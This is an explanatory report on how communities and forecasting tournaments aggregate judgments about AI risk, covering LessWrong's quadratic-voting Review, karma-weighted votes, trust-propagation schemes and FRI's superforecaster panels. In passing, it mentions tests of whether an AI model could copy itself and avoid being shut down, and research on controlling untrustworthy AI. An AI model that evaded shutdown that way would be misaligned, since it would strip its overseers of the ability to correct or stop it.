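Suppose a long ballot asks whether a new safety test reliably detects dangerous behaviour in AI models, and in fact the test does not. Eighty voters rightly doubt the test but care more about other items, so they cast only 2 votes each against it, or 160 in all. Twenty voters wrongly believe in it and cast 9 votes each, or 180 in all. The wrong side wins, though it would have lost an ordinary vote by 80 to 20. If the test did work, identical votes would have let 20 informed people overcome 80 who were mildly mistaken.

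The quadratic rule limits the damage. If each credit counted as one vote, the twenty believers would win by 1,620 to 320, and a few of them would be enough to win. But there is little reason to expect people with stronger convictions to know more about AI, given how overconfident Carlini's readers were.

People who care about only one subject have a further advantage. On a ballot that covers many subjects, someone who cares only about AI can spend all 100 credits on an AI proposal, casting 10 votes, and give up nothing. Someone who cares equally about AI, schools, housing and health would spend 25 credits on the AI proposal and cast 5 votes. The first voter may be a researcher who has studied the danger for years, an AI company's employee or a person who has just watched a frightening video.

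A discussion before the vote can correct some mistakes, and Colorado's agencies arranged one. Organisers can also ask forecasters the factual questions and use quadratic voting only for the remaining questions about priorities.

### The LessWrong Review

LessWrong, a forum where many researchers and amateurs discuss AI risk, uses quadratic voting to evaluate ideas. Each year since the winter of 2019–20, its members have voted on which posts from an earlier year contributed most to their thinking. The delay gives initial excitement time to fade. Organisers use the results to choose posts for books or a special page on the site.

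In the LessWrong Review, each voter has 500 points. The nth vote on a post costs n points, so 4 votes cost 10 points and 9 votes cost 45. The total rises a little more slowly than the square of the number of votes, but the incentive is nearly the same.

In the first Review, 59 of 430 eligible members voted on 75 posts, 20 of them about AI. AI posts did well, with "Embedded Agents", on how to reason about an AI that is part of the world it acts on, in first place and "The Rocket Alignment Problem" in second. *2018 Review* reports that the typical post had only 17 voters. A change of 10 to 15 in a post's score could move it about ten places. One member used 465 points to cast 30 votes against a single post, two or three times as many as such a shift required.

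The team also made mistakes. For half the voting period, posts with the fewest nominations came first on the page, and 15 to 30 per cent more people voted on them than on the others. A programming error also let people cast negative votes for fewer points than they should have. The correlation between the results and the site's everyday votes was about 0.36, so the results didn't simply repeat those votes.

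Some voters noticed that they could save points by voting against the posts they didn't favor. If the points used on each post were exactly the square of the votes cast, giving 10 votes to each of five posts would use 500 points. Giving those five 9 votes each and casting one vote against each of the other 45 would have the same effect on the ranking but use 450. The saving is smaller under LessWrong's point scale, but one voter admitted lowering every vote by two points, partly for this reason, which turns a neutral vote into a vote against the post.

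The team had worried beforehand that many members could not tell good AI alignment research from bad. *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* answered that members could follow people whose judgment they trusted. That is sensible for each voter, but several votes may then reflect one expert's opinion. When the team counted only votes from members of the Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers, a technical post called "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?" rose into the top ten overall. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn objected that the method's mathematical advantages assume people strategize individually, whereas they tend to do so in factions. Quinn still thought LessWrong was a nearly ideal place to try it, because its members were engaged, respected each other and had few factions.

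Participation has grown, although it fell in the latest Review. The Review of posts from 2023 had 408 voters, who ranked a paper on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control first (*Voting Results for the 2023 Review*). The Review of posts from 2024 had 363 voters (*Voting Results for the 2024 Review*). Votes from members with more karma, the site's everyday measure of reputation, now also count for more.

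Members discuss the posts for a month before the final vote. The team's announcement of the 2024 Review, *Are we full of bullshit?*, and its comments explain how this can preserve a minority view. A critical review that other members like appears next to the winning post, so readers of the paper on controlling AI also see an argument that this research misses the main danger. But a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so the first person to criticise a weak post may help it get there.

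No one appears to have published a test of whether quadratic voting gives accurate answers to technical questions about AI. The experiments measured preferences, Colorado's lawmakers ranked priorities, and Gitcoin's donors chose projects. LessWrong's members did judge technical work, but according to the announcement, most of the site's questions have no easy experiment to settle them, and even experiments on AI models reveal an uncertain amount about how, when or whether AI will kill everyone. A partial test would be to check whether dated forecasts in high-ranked posts prove more accurate than those in low-ranked posts. One candidate is "AI Timelines", a discussion of when very powerful AI might arrive, which came ninth among the posts of 2023.

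## LessWrong karma: giving trusted members heavier votes

Much of the public argument about AI risk takes place on LessWrong, where members vote on one another's writing all year, not only in the annual Review. These votes determine what other readers see. Under the forum's reputation system, members earn points, called karma, when others vote for their writing, and those with more karma cast heavier votes. Chatbot Arena can't tell a specialist from a beginner, and LessWrong tries to solve that problem by letting the community decide whom to trust.

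### How karma becomes voting power

A post's karma is the sum of the votes on it, with downvotes subtracted, and a member's karma is the total for everything they have written. One click casts a normal vote, and holding the button down casts a strong one. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* lists what they are worth. Some of the steps are:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
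| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Vote strength rises much more slowly than karma. A member with 500,000 karma has a thousand times as much as a member with 500, but the first member's strong vote counts only about three times as much (16 against 5).

Suppose thirty newcomers upvote a post arguing that a popular method of controlling AI models will fail, adding one point each. Three established members, with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 karma, think the argument is poor and cast strong downvotes worth 10, 11 and 13 points. Leaving aside the author's own vote, the post scores 30 − 34 = −4, although 91 per cent of voters liked it. The front page ranks recent posts by karma and age, so few other people will see it. If the thirty had 100 karma each and all cast strong upvotes, each vote would be worth 3 points and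 the post would score 56.

The result therefore depends partly on how freely people use strong votes, and the site relies mostly on their restraint. One member who checked six weeks of their own voting had cast strong votes on fewer than 2 per cent of comments, but said they often used them in community controversies. Others with heavy votes use them less as their power grows, because most comments score between 0 and 10 and one such vote would outweigh the rest. Critics reply that this restraint can break down, since anyone who suspects others of voting strongly has a reason to do the same. Heavy votes are also hard to keep secret, because only a few people could make a quiet comment suddenly gain 13 points.

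The developers introduced weighting partly to stop waves of new members from swamping the site's culture. They also thought that counting how many people liked a post would reward clickbait and loyalty to a side, as it does elsewhere on the internet. Weighting also makes fake accounts less useful, because a new account's vote is worth one point however it is cast, and an attacker would need 34 of them to match the three members above. Accounts gain voting power as they earn karma, though, and in 2026 one member complained that posts obviously written by AI had reached about 20 points. The rules forbid mass voting and voting with extra accounts, but moderators rarely look at who voted for what.

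### Separate votes for approval and agreement

In 2022 LessWrong added an agreement vote on comments alongside the existing approval vote. Readers use the approval vote to show whether they think a comment is worth reading, and it counts towards the author's karma. They use the agreement vote to show whether they think the comment is right, and it doesn't affect karma. If a comment arguing that a pause in AI training would backfire stands at +25 for approval and −12 for agreement, readers can see that the community values the argument but mostly rejects its conclusion.

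Some members disliked the change. One thought that agreement should affect the order of comments, because people mostly want to read the correct ones. Another replied that putting comments that match readers' existing beliefs at the top leads towards an echo chamber. Someone else feared that people would click "disagree" instead of writing an objection, which takes more thought and tells the author more.

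One sceptic predicted that karma and agreement scores would usually move together, except for well-argued views that readers reject, obvious truths that add nothing, and heated disputes. If so, a separate agreement vote still helps with arguments about AI risk, which are often well argued but rejected, or part of a heated dispute.

### The Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum, launched in 2018 by the team behind LessWrong, gives a smaller group of researchers a separate vote. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, updated in 2021, 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Working professionally on AI alignment was not enough to qualify. An administrator explained in *How does one get invited to the alignment forum* that members' votes also count toward a separate Alignment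 Forum karma score, so readers can compare the specialists' opinion with everyone's.

The two groups can disagree about what matters most. In the Review of posts from 2020, voters as a whole ranked microCOVID, a calculator for the risk of catching COVID, first. Alignment Forum voters and members with at least 1,000 karma instead chose a draft report on when very powerful AI might arrive. The rest of the top ten was almost the same either way.

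In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a researcher described applying for membership three times and hearing back only through a personal contact. The researcher had co-written a post on the forum but could not answer comments there, and warned against giving the impression of an "old boys' club". An administrator apologised, called the block on co-authors a bug, and explained that the team invites people and does not answer applications. Nearly all the researchers the team had consulted said they would not join an open forum, because most online discussion is low quality.

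Promotion has an advantage over an ordinary vote for finding new ideas because someone with a useful warning, such as a hospital technician, needs to convince only one Alignment Forum member, though that member must first notice the post on LessWrong. Since August 2021, outsiders have also been able to submit work directly to the Alignment Forum. Its reviewers promise a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if they reject a submission.

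### What an early vote does

Voters on LessWrong normally see a post's score before they vote, which gives early votes extra influence. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured this effect on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly changed the starting scores of some of 101,281 comments and compared them with the rest, according to MIT News (2013). Because the changes were random, better writing could not explain any resulting difference in scores.

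Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, found that a false upvote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to upvote and raised the final score by 25 per cent on average. A false downvote had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it. Taylor concluded that ratings are path dependent, meaning that a comment's final score depends on the order in which votes arrive. An attacker on such a site would gain more from early upvotes for a friend than from early downvotes for an enemy.

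Each LessWrong post begins with its author's own strong upvote, so a post by someone with 100,000 karma starts at 13 points and a newcomer's starts at 1. If LessWrong's readers behaved like those in the experiment, the higher starting score would also attract more upvotes to established authors' posts.

Members may not behave that way, because some vote a comment up or down towards the score they think it deserves, which would correct an early error. One member worried that a high starting score would discourage upvoting.

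### Comparing karma with later judgments

One of the few checks on whether karma tracks quality is its correlation with the first Review's results. The correlation was about 0.36, so karma accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in the votes. Without one post that voters had marked down because of who wrote it, the correlation was 0.43. The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 points and much less clear above that.

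One member suspected that popular posts had attracted votes just because they were popular. Another pointed out that the link between karma and Review votes might be inflated, since people mostly vote in the Review for posts they have read, and more people read posts with high karma. Many of the people who vote on karma also vote in the Review, so it is a poor independent test.

There is less evidence from outside the voters' own circle. The Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site with a similar voting system, relies on the assumption that posts with more karma have more impact. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* calls this assumption reasonable, but the discussion there includes a guess that the correlation is not strong. No one seems to have published a comparison of members' karma with the accuracy of their forecasts.

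### The dispute over weighted votes

Czynski (2021), in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, argued that heavier votes for well-known members damage a forum devoted to clear thinking. Respected people always influence others by what they say. Weighted voting extends that influence to everything they endorse, and because scores are visible, each reader knows that everyone else has seen the endorsement too. Members then treat well-known people as right by default and forget that those people should have to keep earning trust. Czynski's milder remedies included sorting by unweighted votes and not counting comment karma towards vote strength, and the strongest was to remove votes on comments altogether.

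A member of the site's team replied that there was little factional voting and that newcomers regularly wrote excellent posts, gained reputation and changed the culture. The team member did not want most people on the internet to have "an equal vote here". Another commenter thought Czynski had not shown whether social influence was doing harm or good. The commenter argued that it would do harm if high-karma members judged worse than others or drowned out useful outsiders, but might do good if they judged better.

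The person who believed they had first suggested weighted votes for LessWrong came to agree with Czynski that the system has a serious drawback, though perhaps not one that outweighs the benefits. If they were starting again, they would experiment with having no votes at all.

*Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised another problem. Vote strength rises as members accumulate karma, so newer posts score higher than equally good old ones. Its author had written fewer than a dozen posts there and already had a strong vote worth 5 points. Defenders of the forum's system say that members with high karma usually have good taste and that their votes do much of the moderation.

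### How much heavier should a trusted vote be?

For yes-or-no questions of fact, there is an exact answer if voters make their mistakes independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Suppose the thirty newcomers above are each right 55 per cent of the time and the three established members 70 per cent. Their weights are 0.20 and 0.85, so an established member should count about four times as much as a newcomer. The newcomers' weights total 6.0 and the established members' total 2.5, so the odds are about 32 to 1 that the newcomers are right. LessWrong's strong votes reversed the result by giving each established member about eleven times a newcomer's weight. That ratio would be correct only if the established members were right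 about 91 per cent of the time.

If the thirty are not independent, for example because they all followed a link from one angry post on another site, they provide little more evidence than one person. Three experienced members who read the argument separately should then outweigh them. Reputation filters out confident noise best when loud newcomers repeat one another and the trusted members have a record of being right about the subject. Members can build such a record on programming questions, for example, because others can run the code and people who are often wrong lose support.

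Heavier votes can also amplify mistakes that trusted members share. Many of LessWrong's most active members learned about AI risk from the same essays and from each other, and a newcomer who points out a shared mistake may receive a low score. The members' karma doesn't show whether they share a mistake, because it came from people with the same background. Members can also accumulate karma by writing a lot, since 2,000 comments that earn 5 points each make 10,000 karma. Karma carries over between subjects, so somebody who earned 50,000 karma by writing about psychology can cast an 11-point vote on a technical paper about AI.

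### Weighting people by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method for combining expert opinions, which researchers have used for nuclear safety and volcanic risk, weights experts by measured accuracy. Organisers include test questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and should be 90 per cent sure the truth lies between the low and the high. Over many questions, about 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45 per cent between the low and middle values, 45 per cent between the middle and high values, and 5 per cent above the high value.

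The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Suppose that on ten test questions, the true answers fall 0, 5, 4 and 1 times into Ann's four ranges, and 2, 3, 2 and 3 times into Bob's. Ann scores about 0.68 and Bob about 0.014. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can earn a high weight by giving ranges of zero to infinity. If their ranges were equally narrow, Ann would count nearly 50 times as much as Bob. With a typical cut-off of 0.05, Bob would have no weight.

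Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a score that combines calibration and narrowness. The gain came from much narrower ranges, and the weighted groups were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

The method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real one. Organisers could test AI experts on next year's benchmark results, but it is unclear whether short-run accuracy identifies people who can estimate the chance of a catastrophe decades away. On LessWrong, someone proposed giving accurate forecasters a badge. One reply was that readers learn little from a correct prediction unless the forecaster also explains the reasoning, and that prediction sites already reward accuracy.

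### Passing trust along a network

Google's original PageRank treats a link to a web page as a vote, and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves rank highly. The definition is circular, but a computer can start with equal scores and repeat the calculation until they stop changing. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina adapted the idea in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off corrupted files as good ones. In their system, EigenTrust, each user divides their trust among the people they have had good dealings with:

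trust in a person = (1 − a) × (trust received from others) + a × (starting trust)

Here a is a small fraction, such as 0.15, and only a few users whom the organisers already trust have any starting trust.

This limits fake accounts because they can't create trust by praising one another. Suppose an attacker fools one real member, who holds 1 per cent of all trust and gives a twentieth of it to a fake account. With a = 0.15, the attacker receives 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425 per cent of all trust each round. The fake accounts can pass trust among themselves, but they lose 15 per cent each time, so their total settles at 0.0425 / 0.15, or about 0.28 per cent, whether there are ten accounts or 10,000. Plain PageRank limits fake accounts less because it gives every page some starting trust, including fake ones.

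When LessWrong's developers considered a PageRank-like version of karma, one member objected that colluding groups could game it, as websites had gamed Google. Others replied that Google had kept adjusting its rules and that a forum has fewer attackers. Collusion works if real, trusted members take part, because they have trust to pass on.

The starting list matters even more. If it contains only insiders, an outsider whom none of the insiders' contacts trusts gets a score of zero, however good the outsider's work is. A prototype called *EigenKarma* avoids a central list by starting from each user's own votes and following trust outwards. Two people can therefore see different scores for the same post, which suits a personal reading list but not a group that needs one decision. EigenKarma's developers were trying it in a few communities, including the AI safety group Apart Research.

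### The "surprisingly popular" answer

In a 2017 *Nature* paper, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that doesn't require a track record. Organisers ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. The rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the answer is no also expect many others to say yes, because they understand the mistake. If 65 per cent say yes but people predicted, on average, that 80 per cent would, then "no" has 35 per cent support against a predicted 20 per cent, and the rule picks "no".

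This reasoning is fairly general. Suppose 95 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 per cent would if it were not. Someone who is unsure will predict a share between the two. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the true share is 65 per cent. That is the lowest share anyone should predict, so fewer people say yes than the group predicts on average.

In tests with 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also said how confident they were, it made 35.8 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2 per cent fewer than votes weighted by confidence, so weighting by confidence also improved on a majority vote.

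The rule could help correct a shared bias about AI if some people know a fact that most have missed and also know what most people believe. It works less well if respondents misjudge what others think. If 5 per cent of people believe a conspiracy theory and everyone expects 2 per cent to, the theory counts as surprisingly popular. The rule also can't settle a choice between values, because neither answer is correct.

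A small organised group could also exploit it. Suppose 60 of 100 honest people answer yes, and their average prediction is that 55 per cent will. "Yes" wins because it is more popular than predicted. Ten attackers then answer no and predict that everyone will say yes. Support for "yes" falls to 54.5 per cent while the average prediction rises to 59.1, so the rule now picks "no", even though "yes" still leads by 60 votes to 50. Using the median prediction would weaken this attack, and drawing respondents at random, as deliberative polls do, would make it hard for the attackers to get into the sample.

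## Forecasting tournaments on AI

The organisers of a forecasting tournament ask people how likely certain events are by certain dates, and score the answers once the dates have passed. Unlike karma on LessWrong, which depends on what other members think, these scores depend on what happened. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, funded the best-known tournaments, which ran from 2011 to 2015, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock led the winning team. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of today's superforecasters finished in the top 2 per cent in one of those years and continued to do well in later ones. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells their forecasts.

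Most of those questions were about world politics and economics and resolved within a year or two, but many questions about AI risk concern unprecedented events decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, has been testing how well the method works on these questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 169 people forecast on 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. FRI (2025) later counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these two numbers the other way round, but FRI's later count must be right because Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The experts specialised in different dangers, only about 30 of them in AI.

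Participants forecast in four stages: alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. FRI paid for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It could score the questions that resolved by 2030 in the usual way, but participants could not wait until 2100 for payment, and FRI could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

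### Scoring questions that nobody can check

For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, a method Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested the year before in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups, and each person predicts the other group's median answer. The smaller the squared gap between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and competent has no better strategy than to work out the most likely truth, since the other group will be trying to do the same.

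The method can fail if people expect others to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and all three win if their answers match. If everyone says 0, nobody gains by changing their answer, so the lazy result is as stable as the careful one. The lazy result stops being stable if the other two know that one forecaster always does the modelling, because they must then do it too to match that answer.

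A forecaster who knows something the other group has probably missed also has an incentive to ignore it, so Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that none of them finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Karger and colleagues also recommend keeping team membership anonymous, because friends on opposite teams could otherwise agree on their answers.

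In June 2021 they tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, using ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, also for prizes, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The table shows the typical participant's squared error, in standard deviations above or below the third group's average, so lower is better.

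| Reward | Participants | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| None for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Being right | 423 | −0.53 |
| Being right (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of estimates, ordinary scoring did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51).

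These questions resolved within a month, and the superforecasters whom participants were trying to match were more accurate. Both conditions may fail for forecasts about 2100. If both groups make the same mistake about AI, participants win by predicting that mistake. FRI reduced this problem in its tournament by asking people for their own forecast and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. A participant who thought the risk was 10 per cent and expected everyone else to say 1 per cent could record both numbers without losing money. But the prize rewarded only the predictions about other people, so participants had less reason to work on their own forecast.

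### What the two groups predicted

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these median forecasts:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

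The experts' estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The two groups were much closer on nuclear war, and they agreed more about AI in the next few years than about its long-run dangers, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

Estimates of very small probabilities like these depend on how organisers ask for them. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public to give the risk of extinction as odds (such as 1 in 10,000) instead of percentages, their estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. Commenters on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether the experts' 3 per cent was partly an effect of the percentage format. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on people who think about probabilities for a living, but the tournament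 had not tested this.

The two groups disagreed less about what to do than about the size of the risk. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as AI catastrophe (4 per cent against 2.13 per cent). They probably thought AI safety was underfunded compared with the other causes. A government that looked only at the gap between the forecasts of 0.38 and 3 per cent would miss this agreement.

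### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion, although both had a financial reason to share their best arguments. If participants had treated each other's opinions as evidence, their forecasts should have moved closer together. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

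Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One had spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by the time they came. The team consisted of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that written comments were adequate for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Many people also dropped out, including 51 per cent of the experts and 19 per cent of the superforecasters, according to another commenter.

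The Forecasting Research Institute removed most of these obstacles in a smaller project in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that an AI catastrophe would end or permanently cripple civilisation by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the discussions were not the reason.

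The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The worried group would worry somewhat less if the tests found nothing, and the sceptics somewhat more if they found something, but either result would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

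The two sides mostly agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. They gave similar chances, 30 and 40 per cent respectively, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and the worried group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and neither starting point is a forecast that can be scored by 2030.

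### The first 38 results

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the 38 questions that had resolved. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what happened on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

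| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they weren't independent, because a single period of fast progress would produce all of them. The results therefore reflect one large misjudgment about the speed of AI more than four separate ones.

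Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The superforecasters were closer because they expected less change, which is also why they did worse on AI.

These errors largely cancelled out. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, who were each judged on questions in their own field. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score was 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant's. That is roughly the gap between the middle person in a group of 100 and the third worst. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about another standard deviation.

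Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the recent trend. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on those.

### Does accuracy say anything about extinction?

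FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run dangers were all close to zero. This is a weak test, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI.

Reciprocal scores measure how well people predict others' forecasts, and people with higher scores gave lower estimates of every risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the five top-scoring AI experts. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, not experts. They are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, so a high score may show only that they know each other's opinions.

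If the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, correcting that should raise their estimate of its danger, but the estimate would still be well below the experts'. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that cheap AI would be able to replace human labour entirely by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent.

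### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a fixed panel about AI roughly once a month. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts for it, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. For most questions about quantities, each person gives a middle estimate, a low one with a 25 per cent chance that the result will fall below it, and a high one with a 25 per cent chance that the result will exceed it. Researchers can then separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. In the first three surveys, uncertainty and disagreement each made up about half of the total variation.

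Repeating the surveys lets FRI see whether forecasters learn. Benjamin Todd, a writer and panel member, compared many of the panel's forecasts with what had happened by the autumn of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that the superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that the experts had underestimated it too. The table combines some of Todd's comparisons with the panel's own reports.

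| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) by 2030 | 75% (experts, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) by the end of 2030 | 33% (experts, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
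| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

METR measures the third quantity by how long the task would take a human expert. Experts took care over the first three forecasts. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each early survey, and many wrote explanations. The programming score is less impressive than it looks, because the test had only 15 hard problems. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three of these problems, though no single model had solved more than one.

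The panel has raised its expectations, but slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members again rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. In 2026, the median expert expected most of the panel to agree around 2050, if it ever did, that AI could outdo skilled professionals at nearly all desk work. The superforecasters expected this agreement in 2047.

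### A problem that researchers expected AI to solve in 2054

The widest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI models to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

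The panel did slightly better in August and September 2025. Its experts' median forecast was a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). If the median rose steadily between 2030 and 2040, it would pass 50 per cent in about 2037. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

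Some of the low figures reflected the prize rules rather than views about AI. The rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, and many forecasters thought this alone ruled out 2027 and 2030. Others argued that the problems needed creative leaps that the current kind of AI could not make, or pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. People who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who in January 2025 expected to solve one within about a year and a half. FRI reports that the more doubtful forecasters mostly ignored that statement or dismissed it as company talk. The prediction was roughly right about both the date and the problem, although another company solved it first.

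Every group on the panel seems to have made much the same mistake. The experts, the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, and so did the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers among the experts. Neither a larger panel nor a more varied one of this kind would have removed this shared bias. Individuals did disagree, though, and a quarter of the experts put the chance of success by 2030 at 50 per cent or more. If FRI counts the September proof when it resolves the question, their Brier scores will be 0.25 or lower (lower is better), while the median forecast of 20 per cent will score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Using the median limits the effect of a few wild guesses, but in this case it also hid the forecasts that were closest.

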